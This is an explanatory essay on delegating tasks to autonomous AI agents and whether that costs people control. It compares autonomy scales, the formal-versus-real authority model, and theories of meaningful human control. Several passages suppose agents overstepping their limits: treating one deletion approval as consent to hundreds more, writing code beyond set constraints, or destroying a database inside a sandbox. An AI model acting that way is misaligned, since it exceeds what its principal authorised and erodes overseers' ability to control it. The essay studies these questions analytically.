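# Delegating tasks to autonomous agents and the loss of human control

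## What delegation, autonomy and control mean

Delegation means handing a task to another party together with some authority to decide how to do it. People delegate to employees, solicitors and travel agents, and now to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world through tools, software or a body. It might sort a person's mail, repair a company's code or carry boxes around a warehouse. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

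A long-standing argument holds that this kind of delegation costs people control. Set out as a chain, it goes like this:

1. A delegated task needs discretion: the agent has to choose at least some of the steps.
2. Discretion reduces the principal's step-by-step control.
3. An agent that chooses its own steps may act in ways that nobody foresaw.
4. People end up as bystanders, present at the agent's actions or affected by them but unable to direct them.
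5. So designers must build in transparency and accountability from the start.

Transparency here means giving the people who need it information about what an agent is doing, has done and may do. Accountability means that someone must explain an action to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how people gave up control of their tools in stages. Someone using a hammer has full control of it, knows why it works, knows the rule against hitting people with it, and can break that rule if their family is in danger. As tools became systems of many parts, users no longer understood how the parts worked and let the system run its own basic operations, gaining efficiency "at the expense of exhaustive control". The passenger in a self-driving car also delegates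 the job of obeying the traffic rules. In 2020, however, the passenger still had to judge when a rule should give way. In a dangerous situation or a safety dilemma, responsibility returned to the human, who by then might have had little to do with the driving.

The steps in this argument are different kinds of claims. A delegated task needs discretion almost by definition, since someone who dictates every keystroke is still making all the decisions. It follows directly that discretion reduces step-by-step control. But control is the ability to direct, limit, stop and reverse what an agent does, and a principal who stops directing the steps might keep the other abilities. Whether agents act in unforeseen ways, and whether people end up watching, are questions of fact. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that transparency and accountability are hard to add once an agent is at work,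 because otherwise people could wait for problems to appear and fix them then.

### Autonomy, agency and capability

Writers on the subject often use these words for one another, and the argument looks stronger or weaker depending on which one they mean.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without human involvement. Fisher and colleagues count a system as autonomous if it *can* make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy by how far developers *designed* the agent to operate without its user. This second definition treats autonomy as a choice developers make about how the agent is set up, rather than as a property of the agent itself. It is more useful for questions about control because it separates autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs a task. For example,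 a simple script that runs unattended all night has more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

Organisations that deploy agents must also decide how much autonomy to permit them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of "allowed autonomy", which reflect how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on for an agent. At the lowest level, agents act only when a person calls them. At the third, they carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, so a mistake can lead to a bad action rather than just bad advice. The paper predicts that most real-world applications will stay at the third level or below.

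Agency is the hardest of these words. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define it as something a system either has or lacks, and list four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
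- goal-directedness, the degree to which it behaves as if built to achieve some quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the document. A more agentic system does all of that when given a topic, and the researcher no longer specifies, and perhaps can no longer specify, which papers count as relevant. Chan and colleagues draw on principal-agent theory in economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent who has different incentives and information, and does not tell the agent how to complete it.

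In this scheme, autonomy corresponds mostly to directness of impact. Chan and colleagues conclude that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency. A welding arm on a car line, for example, is highly autonomous because it may run for weeks with no operator. But engineers have fixed its path in advance, it weighs no alternatives, and its actions affect only the product in front of it. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse, an agent that has more agency because it can use a wide range of tools, but less autonomy because it keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

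An early step in the chain of argument fails for the welding arm because nobody gave it discretion, so nobody need fear how the arm will use it. The arm can still malfunction and hurt someone, but Chan and colleagues treat bugs and mistakes as a separate problem. They worry about unforeseen behaviour from a system that works as built but pursues a goal whose means its designers left open. An unattended run, however long, is therefore a warning sign only if the method is left open.

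Guidelines on AI often call for protecting *human* autonomy, which is distinct from the autonomy of machines. The philosopher Prunkl, who puts machine "autonomy" in quotation marks, asks whether there is any trade-off between the two. Using the same word for both is not a reason to assume there is one.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models existed. The best-known early scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. At the lowest of its ten levels, the person makes all the decisions and the computer carries them out. Further up, the computer lists options and then recommends one. At the fifth level it acts if the person approves, and at the sixth it announces what it is about to do in time for a veto. At the top four levels the computer does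 the whole job, and the main difference between them is how much it tells the person afterwards. It reports everything at the seventh level, answers only if asked at the eighth, and reports whatever it judges worth reporting at the ninth. At the tenth it also decides whether to do the job at all.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from there through the car industry's levels of driving automation to the scale of Feng and colleagues, which it adopts. Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 against building fully autonomous agents, drew up a competing scale, a table of who controls what at each level. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind named the AI's role at each level, while Feng and colleagues named the user's, so the labels are easy to confuse. In the version that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, "AI as a consultant" is a system that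 responds when prompted, while "user as a consultant" is nearly the opposite, an agent that takes the lead and asks the person for advice.

The five user roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with a research report on the economic impact of generative AI, keeping the model, the tools and the request constant and changing only the person's part. The same comparison works with an inbox. Suppose the owner of a small repair shop returns from two weeks away to 1,400 unread messages and tells an agent to tidy them up. The agent can read, label, archive, delete, unsubscribe and send.

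As an **operator** (level 1), the owner does the planning. She decides to start with newsletters, opens one, and asks the agent to find the rest from the same sender. The agent may suggest archiving them, but it acts only when she asks it to or approves its suggestion. She therefore sees every change, and she can stop the agent by giving it no more requests.

As a **collaborator** (level 2), she plans the work together with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and she strikes out a step, assigns it the newsletters and receipts, and keeps the customers' mail for herself. They then work at the same time, so the agent now acts in the inbox while she is looking elsewhere. A shared record of progress lets her see what she missed. She can edit the agent's work or take over its share at any moment.

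At level 3 the agent leads and she is the **consultant**. It plans the whole clear-out, shows her the plan, and asks about things only she knows, such as how long she keeps supplier invoices and whether the man who writes every week is a customer or a nuisance. She more or less sets the policy, and the agent applies it to each case. She sees the results as they build up, and she can pause the work, ask for changes and have steps run again. But she may have no way to take over the work herself, because she now influences it through messages.

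As an **approver** (level 4), she makes most of her decisions before the work begins. She lists the actions that need her consent, such as permanent deletion and sending mail. The task's scope is the set of actions she has authorised, and a checkpoint is any point where the agent must pause until a person or a rule lets it continue. The agent shows her its plan but does not ask for feedback. It then archives, labels and unsubscribes by itself, and returns to her only when it reaches something on her list, something it considers consequential, or an obstacle such as a missing password. If she refuses an action, only that action stops. The main risk comes from actions she did not think to list. For example, the agent might unsubscribe her from a dull-looking bulletin that a manufacturer also used to announce safety recalls. It would ask her first only if it recognised that the bulletin mattered,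 and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could reliably do so.

As an **observer** (level 5), she only makes the request. When the agent hits an obstacle, it tries other approaches. She can read a log of what it has done, but she cannot correct the agent or give it a hint. Her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off at once.

The switch cannot restore a deleted message. More generally, the roles on the scale describe how a person can direct, limit and stop an agent, but cover very little about reversing what it did. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), the design of the agent's autonomy determines whether a person must approve an action, while the action itself determines whether anyone can undo it. At all five levels, archiving a message is easy to reverse and sending one is hard to reverse. An approver who clicked "yes" on an angry reply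 to a customer is no better able to recall it than an observer who found it in the log.

Agents at the same level can also differ in how much say the person has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which classifies deployed agents on the scale of Feng and colleagues, records separately which actions need approval, whether one approval covers all later actions, and whether the user can withdraw it. If the shop owner approves the first deletion and the agent treats that as consent to the other six hundred, she has become an observer with respect to deletions.

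Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. A chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user. Two programs that consult each other at every turn could therefore be rated at a low autonomy level even if no person is involved. An assessment of human control should instead consider the role of the principal at the start of the chain.

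An autonomy level is harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This seems to bring capability back into the measure. An agent may fail alone because it is incompetent or because its developers made it wait for consent it never received, and it gets the same score in both cases unless evaluators can distinguish them from the record of the user's involvement.

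### Two kinds of bystander

The word "bystander" in the argument has a history in robotics. In 2003 Jean Scholtz, a researcher on human-robot interaction, sorted the people around a robot into five roles. A supervisor watches the overall situation and sets the goals. An operator steers the robot or adjusts its behaviour, a mechanic repairs it, and a peer works alongside it. A bystander shares the robot's surroundings and has no authority over it, but still needs some idea of what it will do next. For example, a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car may well make it brake, but cannot tell it where to go.

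People who say that agents turn us into bystanders tend to conflate two different situations. The first is that of the sidelined supervisor, who is formally in charge of an agent but in practice only watches or approves. The shop owner risks becoming one at level 4 and is one by design at level 5. In Scholtz's terms, she is a supervisor in title but has only a bystander's powers. The second is that of the affected third party, who never delegated anything and cannot instruct the agent. One of the 1,400 messages is a complaint from a customer whose brakes failed after a repair. If the agent files it under "old correspondence", that customer is also a bystander, and can neither read the agent's log nor switch the agent off.

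Better controls could restore the supervisor's control, since the supervisor already has the authority to use them. They would not directly help the customer, who appears at none of the five levels because the scale describes only the user's role. Moving the owner from observer back to operator might help the customer if the owner reads the complaint and cares about it, but it might equally give a careless owner more control. An argument based on the principal's loss of control therefore does not automatically apply to people outside the arrangement.

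### The objection that agency is a social relation

Some critics reject this vocabulary. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is not a property of an individual system, so it makes no sense to say that a model's agency is "increasing". They cite Chan and colleagues as an example of this usage. In their view, people ascribe agency to one another and to things in particular settings, and agency is closely connected to who is accountable to whom. They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

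Their evidence comes partly from the history of AI research. Borrowing from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, they divide agency into flexibility (controlling one's behaviour, composing it to some end, and anticipating how others will react) and accountability (being open to praise or blame, and having a right or duty to act). They then look for these elements in six influential definitions of an agent from the 1990s. Five of the six include control and composition but no element of accountability. The sixth, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes obligation to others.

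This shows fairly well that AI researchers built a notion of agency that leaves out the social part. It shows that the notion is incoherent only to someone who already accepts that accountability is part of what "agency" means, which is the point in dispute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they use "agency" in a narrow sense for algorithmic systems, and a narrow sense can still be useful. Timaite and Castelle also rely on Kockelman's view that language models have only a tenuous relation to the world beyond their text. But Kockelman was discussing models without outside software, which differ from an agent that reads a live inbox and sends mail from it.

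The objection to "increasing" is stronger. Chan and colleagues list four characteristics of agency but don't explain how to combine them. If one system needs less instruction about how to reach a goal and another plans further ahead, their account doesn't settle which is more agentic. It can rank two systems only when one has at least as much of every characteristic as the other, as with the automatic literature reviewer and the search engine. Some of the characteristics also depend on the deployment as well as the model. A model that can send email has a much more direct impact on the world than the same model when it can only draft it. Saying that one model has more agency than the last therefore often leaves out the effect of how each is deployed.

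*Agency in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zafari and Koeszegi, 2022) also treats agency as something that emerges from interaction. In its experiment, participants watched a video of a person and a robot assembling a product and answered questions as if they were that person. The robot behaved predictably in one version and unpredictably in the other. People who attributed high agency to the robot viewed it negatively only when they also felt they had little control over the work. The experiment measured feelings in response to a video, not how much control anyone had. Still, it suggests that people are troubled more by their own position in the arrangement than by anything they see in the machine.

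Timaite and Castelle also raise the practical worry that calling a product an agent gives its maker an opportunity to blame the product. Chan and colleagues anticipate this and insist that a system's agency shifts no moral responsibility away from humans, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* takes a similar position on the grounds that people decide to deploy such agents, even though they may be unable to control them directly or foresee exactly what they will do. The remaining disagreement is over whether the word "agent" misleads the public regardless of what the people using it intend, and settling that would take evidence about the public.

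Most of the chain of argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on saying that the system *has* agency. It requires a principal who leaves the method open, a system whose choices take effect without a person in between, and outcomes that nobody foresaw. The relational view does change the place of accountability, which comes last in the chain, as something designers add because people have lost some control. Timaite and Castelle put it first, arguing that society ought to license a system to act in a given domain, with someone answerable for it, before calling it an agent means very much. Their example is the driverless car, for which the State of California has both granted and revoked permission to operate without having to settle how much agency a car has.

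## The case that giving an agent more autonomy costs people control

People who hold this view argue that we lose control of a machine by letting it make more of the decisions, even when it works perfectly, and that an off switch or a right of approval restores less control than one might expect. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), before anyone had built an AI agent in today's sense.

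### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener first rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

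He conceded that people may eventually understand the behaviour of every machine they build. But understanding might take years, while the machine might finish its task in minutes. People can still criticise what it does, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Even if they have a working way to stop the machine, they may use it too late to prevent harm.

Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Control requires information as well as the power to act. Suppose an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. He can switch it off on any day, but unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

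The factory also shows how an order can differ from what the person giving it wants, since the owner asked for bottles but wanted a profit. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. He also imagined a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points even though the country does not survive. He advised anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interrupt to make sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

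Wiener gave that advice about action so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. If the action is slow or easy to reverse, people have time to notice a badly stated purpose and correct it.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the best-known checkers program of the period, replied in the same journal that September. Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines have wills, but Wiener's factory example doesn't depend on that belief. The factory does exactly what its owner specified, and the trouble comes from the consequences of that specification.

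Samuel (1981) later called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". Two decades without the catastrophe are some evidence for Samuel's view, but most computers then followed procedures that people had written out in full, so they hardly tested a warning about machines that learn. The two men disagreed less about blame than it seems. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener described the danger of computers getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness".

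### The right to decide and the power to decide

Wiener also compared the problem to slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also completely obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could fully have both. He argued that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions because he knew more, even though the Roman had every legal right to command.

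The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this kind of situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

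In the model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one is bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Both have to spend effort to raise their chances. The rest goes as follows:

1. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her.
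2. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match.
3. She accepts the proposal, because *αB* is better than nothing and choosing for herself would be a gamble.
4. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is therefore

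*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

A person who delegates to an agent can veto any of its proposals, but when she is uninformed she has no good reason to. So she approves them, and the agent has real authority without formal authority. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor gullible.

Suppose the owner of the repair shop asks an agent to choose a new parts supplier. The best contract would save her £1,000 (*B*), and the agent's favourite saves her £600 on average (*α* = 0.6). The agent works out what each offer is worth 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9). The table compares a quiet month, when she has a 50% chance of working this out herself, with a busy month, when she has a 10% chance. It leaves out the cost of her time.

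| | Quiet month (*E* = 0.5) | Busy month (*E* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent's choice goes through on her approval | 45% | 81% |
| Expected saving if she keeps the final say | £770 | £586 |
| Expected saving if she gives the agent the final say | £590 | £550 |
| Value of keeping the final say | £180 | £36 |

She has the same formal authority in both months, but her right to overrule the agent loses four-fifths of its value in the busy one. The last row equals *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*. As Aghion and Tirole point out, who has authority matters only when both sides know the consequences of the decision. Otherwise she either has nothing to overrule or doesn't know that she should.

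A better agent also gives her less reason to check. In the model, the benefit of a small increase in *E* is proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*. An extra percentage point of being informed is worth £4.60 to the owner with the agent above, but £1.09 with an agent that is right about the offers 99% of the time and whose choices give her 90% of the best saving. If checking takes her as much effort as before, she will sensibly do less of it.

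Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both weaken a principal's control. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one whose product will soon be obsolete investigates briefly or not at all. Both conditions are common with AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that using such systems also wears down the skills needed to oversee them.

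Aghion and Tirole's model was made for employees, and one part of it may not apply to software. In the model, a principal who interferes less gets more effort from a subordinate, because subordinates who expect to be overruled try less hard. There is no obvious reason why an AI agent would try less hard if it expected to be overruled. The owner still saves time by delegating, but she may not get the extra initiative that makes losing control worthwhile in a firm.

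The model also weakens the case for always keeping approval rights. In the busy month, giving up the final say costs the owner only £36, because she had already lost most of her control by being uninformed. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent starts without permission and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. She stops it only when the expected loss is greater than that cost. If the cost is low, she may keep a good deal of control without approving anything beforehand.

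### Five levels of ceded control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply the argument to agents built on language models. They grade systems on a scale by how much the model decides what the program does. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, and they adapted the scale from a post introducing the company's library for building agents.

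| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on the program's flow | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Chooses between branches that a developer wrote | How functions work | When they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and fills in its inputs | What functions are done | How they are done |
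| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | What functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing listed | Everything |

A simple processor would summarise a message in the shop owner's inbox. A router would send it to the "invoice" or "complaint" branch, and a tool call might search old mail for a customer's name. A multi-step agent would keep labelling, archiving and replying until it judged the job finished, but it could use only functions that a developer had supplied. A fully autonomous agent could write code to delete 600 messages at once, even if the developer had supplied no function for doing so.

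Their thesis is that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". To support it, they collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies, news reports and product marketing, and identified 14 values that agents might serve or damage. They then judged what happens to each value as the level rises, and found three patterns:

- **Inherent** risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level. Language models produce convincing falsehoods, for example, whether or not they can act on them.
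- **Countervailing** effects bring both risk and benefit. A more autonomous agent can save more time, but its owner may spend that time untangling a chain of errors.
- **Amplified** risks grow with autonomy. Privacy, security and safety belong here, and safety worries them most.

A value can fit more than one pattern. Inaccuracy, for example, is inherent in the model, and more autonomy amplifies it because one wrong answer becomes the starting point for the next step.

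Mitchell and colleagues argue that operations that look harmless individually can do harm in combination. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Margaret Mitchell gave the example of agents that summarise email and agents that post on social media. People use agents for each task, but an agent that did both could publish something a friend had written in confidence, perhaps with invented details. Guardrails cover only what people thought to guard against, and an agent that writes its own code can keep creating processes that those guardrails don't cover.

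### Does more autonomy mean more risk?

Part of the thesis is true by definition. Mitchell and colleagues define the levels of autonomy by who controls what, so moving up a level means giving up control, even if agents never do any harm. The claim that giving up control increases risk does need support, and the support they offer varies from value to value.

On privacy, they argue that ceding control creates more potential for breaches outside human control, which is nearly circular. On security, they describe how the risk could arise. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties, but an agent that writes new code might open a route that nobody thought to block.

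Errors also compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. The risk depends on the number of unchecked steps, so a multi-step agent that uses only ready-made functions has the same problem. An agent that writes code can sometimes test that code and fix what fails. Compounding is therefore a stronger reason to check long runs of work than to set the limit on autonomy at writing code.

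The scores are judgement calls. In the main text, nine of the 14 values get worse with autonomy and five are mixed. The appendix has the same totals, but it lists equity as worse instead of mixed and humanlikeness as mixed instead of worse. Mitchell and colleagues also don't weight the values, so the tally can't show that the overall balance worsens. They conclude that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit", yet the benefits listed in their appendix include the most automation and possible breakthroughs on climate. They presumably mean that the risks outweigh these benefits. To justify a line between the fourth and fifth levels, they would need to compare the benefits and risks added by the last step, and they measure neither.

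The scale also leaves out what an agent can access. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. A system at the tool-call level could do that if a developer gave it a payment function and let the model fill in the amount. But a fully autonomous agent on an isolated computer can damage only what is on that computer. Risk therefore rises steadily with the levels only if access stays the same.

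If access stays the same, the thesis is much more convincing. When a model keeps the same accounts but no longer needs a person's approval, it can still do everything it could do before, and it can also do things the person would have refused. The range of possible harm can only stay the same or grow. Whether the *expected* harm grows depends on how often the person would have stepped in and how often they would have been right. Mitchell said in the interview that she once lost three months of work when, with no agent involved and complete control of the computer, she ran a delete command one directory too high.

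Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case strongly supports having people check a machine's output before it leads to an irreversible act. It is less relevant to an agent that renames files, because mistakes there do little harm and people can fix them.

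*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites OECD figures in which AI incidents reported by the media stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to more than 600 after February 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was then a chatbot that answered questions, with very little autonomy. The increase could reflect wider use of AI or more press attention, and the figures don't separate autonomous systems from others.

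### Where the line falls now that agents write code

Mitchell and colleagues word their proposed limit in two ways. In their introduction, they oppose systems that write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". In their table of levels, the top level is simply a model that creates and executes new code, with no mention of constraints. The difference matters much more now than it did in early 2025, because coding agents that write a script, run it, read the error message and try again have become everyday tools. All of these agents are fully autonomous under the table's definition, but only those without adequate limits are under the introduction's.

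Other scales classify the same tools differently. A coding agent that waits for its user's consent before every command is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table but well below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, which grades the user's role. *Defining AI Agents*, from September 2026, says fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which cannot be true if writing and running code is enough to qualify.

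Mitchell's interview suggests that the authors could reply by accepting a well-confined coding agent while still opposing an unconfined one. She said that an agent can write and run its own code inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where people decide what the code can access. She saw the highest risk in agents with no sandbox and no set functions, because then "we have removed all human constraints from what it can do". The authors could add that widespread use doesn't make a practice safe. Mitchell admitted she had "naively thought" that nobody would let systems run untrusted code without oversight, and she expected developers to deploy fully autonomous systems without any human constraints.

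This reply makes the position more defensible, but it replaces a clear limit with a matter of degree. Mitchell herself called sandboxes "not bulletproof". Models sometimes write code that calls software components that don't exist, and attackers have created components under the invented names to gain access to systems. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, so if a company puts its live customer database there, the agent can destroy it. Anyone applying the limit therefore has to ask who sets the constraints, whether the agent can change them, and what it can damage within them.

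Adewumi and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion from a different definition. They use a three-level scale from 1990, on which a system first pursues objectives that people set, then adapts to changes in its environment, and finally develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes thousands of lines to fix a bug its user reported would not qualify, since the user chose the objective. A system that invented its own goals but used only ready-made tools might qualify, although Mitchell and colleagues would place it below their top level.

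Adewumi and colleagues argue that even autonomous weapons at the second level, which adapt but don't choose their own objectives, would pose an existential threat without responsible oversight. On this argument, the danger comes from the missing oversight rather than the level, much as Mitchell's reply attributes it to missing constraints.

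## The case that autonomy and human control can grow together

If the danger comes from missing oversight or constraints, an agent might do more by itself without people losing control of it. Supporters of this view agree that automation has often left people with less control, but they blame poor design and think better designs can increase both autonomy and human control.

### Two axes instead of one

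In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation make the trade-off between automation and human control look inevitable, because on a single scale every step towards automation is also a step away from control. The car industry's levels of driving automation work the same way. Shneiderman instead gives automation and human control an axis each, which makes four quadrants. One of his examples, a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients, could fall in any of the four depending on its design.

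| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses too close together. | Lift, digital camera. The patient squeezes a trigger for more relief, and software chooses a safe dose from sensor readings and medical data. |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine. A drip delivers a fixed amount. | Airbag, pacemaker. A machine chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |

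Shneiderman wants designers to combine high automation with high human control in many cases, though not all. A phone camera sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands, but its owner sees the picture before taking it and can tap the screen to change the focus. An airbag should have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to approve its deployment.

Designs can also give too much control to either the automation or the human. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated flight-control system depended on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

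The two pain-relief designs in the top row show that this argument depends on what control means. With the simpler pump, patients decide how much pain relief they receive, within limits. With the automated one, they ask for more relief and software decides the dose. Because they have given up that decision, they can be equally in control only if control means being able to get the result they want. Automation still takes away control over individual steps, as the traditional scale indicates, but people may keep, or even gain, control over the outcome.

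Lifts and cameras are easy cases because engineers worked out nearly everything they do in advance, whereas AI agents choose many of their own steps. Shneiderman accepted that complex, poorly understood tasks were still a research problem in 2020. He judged that self-driving cars at the time had high automation but inadequate human control, and he set high levels of both as a goal for 2040.

Supporters disagree about the bottom right quadrant, where autonomy is high and human control is low. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats this combination as a fault in general, and gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before a trader can react. Shneiderman accepts it where speed is essential and testing is thorough. The ability to reverse an action can also partly make up for being too slow to stop it. Shneiderman notes that when high-speed trading causes a crash,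 market managers with good logs can often repair the damage.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define what it would take for people to control a machine that acts without them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, began with the debate over autonomous weapons. They argue that having a person present is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little. On the other hand, people can be in control of something that they are not steering at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions:

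- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible.

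A system can produce good results without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink. Responsibility for what a machine does can likewise trace back to an earlier decision by its operator or designer.

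### A self-driving car and a coding agent

A self-driving car has to track conflicting reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a passenger who wants to be home in time for a football match, but also wants to arrive safely and wouldn't mind going slightly over the speed limit. The car should take account of the passenger's plans and still obey traffic law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that it should sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's unusual interpretation of them. If the car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could still meet the tracking condition by giving the car a separate lane.

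The tracing condition is also demanding. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing with a human test driver on board killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski argues that declaring the test driver responsible is not enough to satisfy the condition, because the driver also needs suitable training and a car that makes it possible to act on that responsibility. Ordinary drivers may lack the training too. In a discussion reported in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars.

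Suppose the owner of the repair shop tells a coding agent to stop her website from accepting two bookings for the same hour. The agent writes a rule that allows one booking per hour, which solves the problem. She asked because the shop has only one ramp for lifting cars. To test for tracking, she could ask what the agent would have done if the shop had two ramps. If it would have allowed two bookings, it was responding to her reason. If it would have written the same rule, it only happened to get the right answer, like the classifier that looked for snow.

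The same arrangement might fail the tracing condition. The owner knows customers will blame her if the website loses their bookings, but she doesn't realise the agent can alter her customer records. The engineers who built the agent know it can, but assume she checks its changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. In each case, no one person both understands the system and feels responsible for what it does.

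Meaningful human control is different from the ability to direct, limit, stop and reverse what an agent does. It requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons, but these may be the reasons of lawmakers or designers, so a car could be under meaningful human control even though its passenger has no way to stop it.

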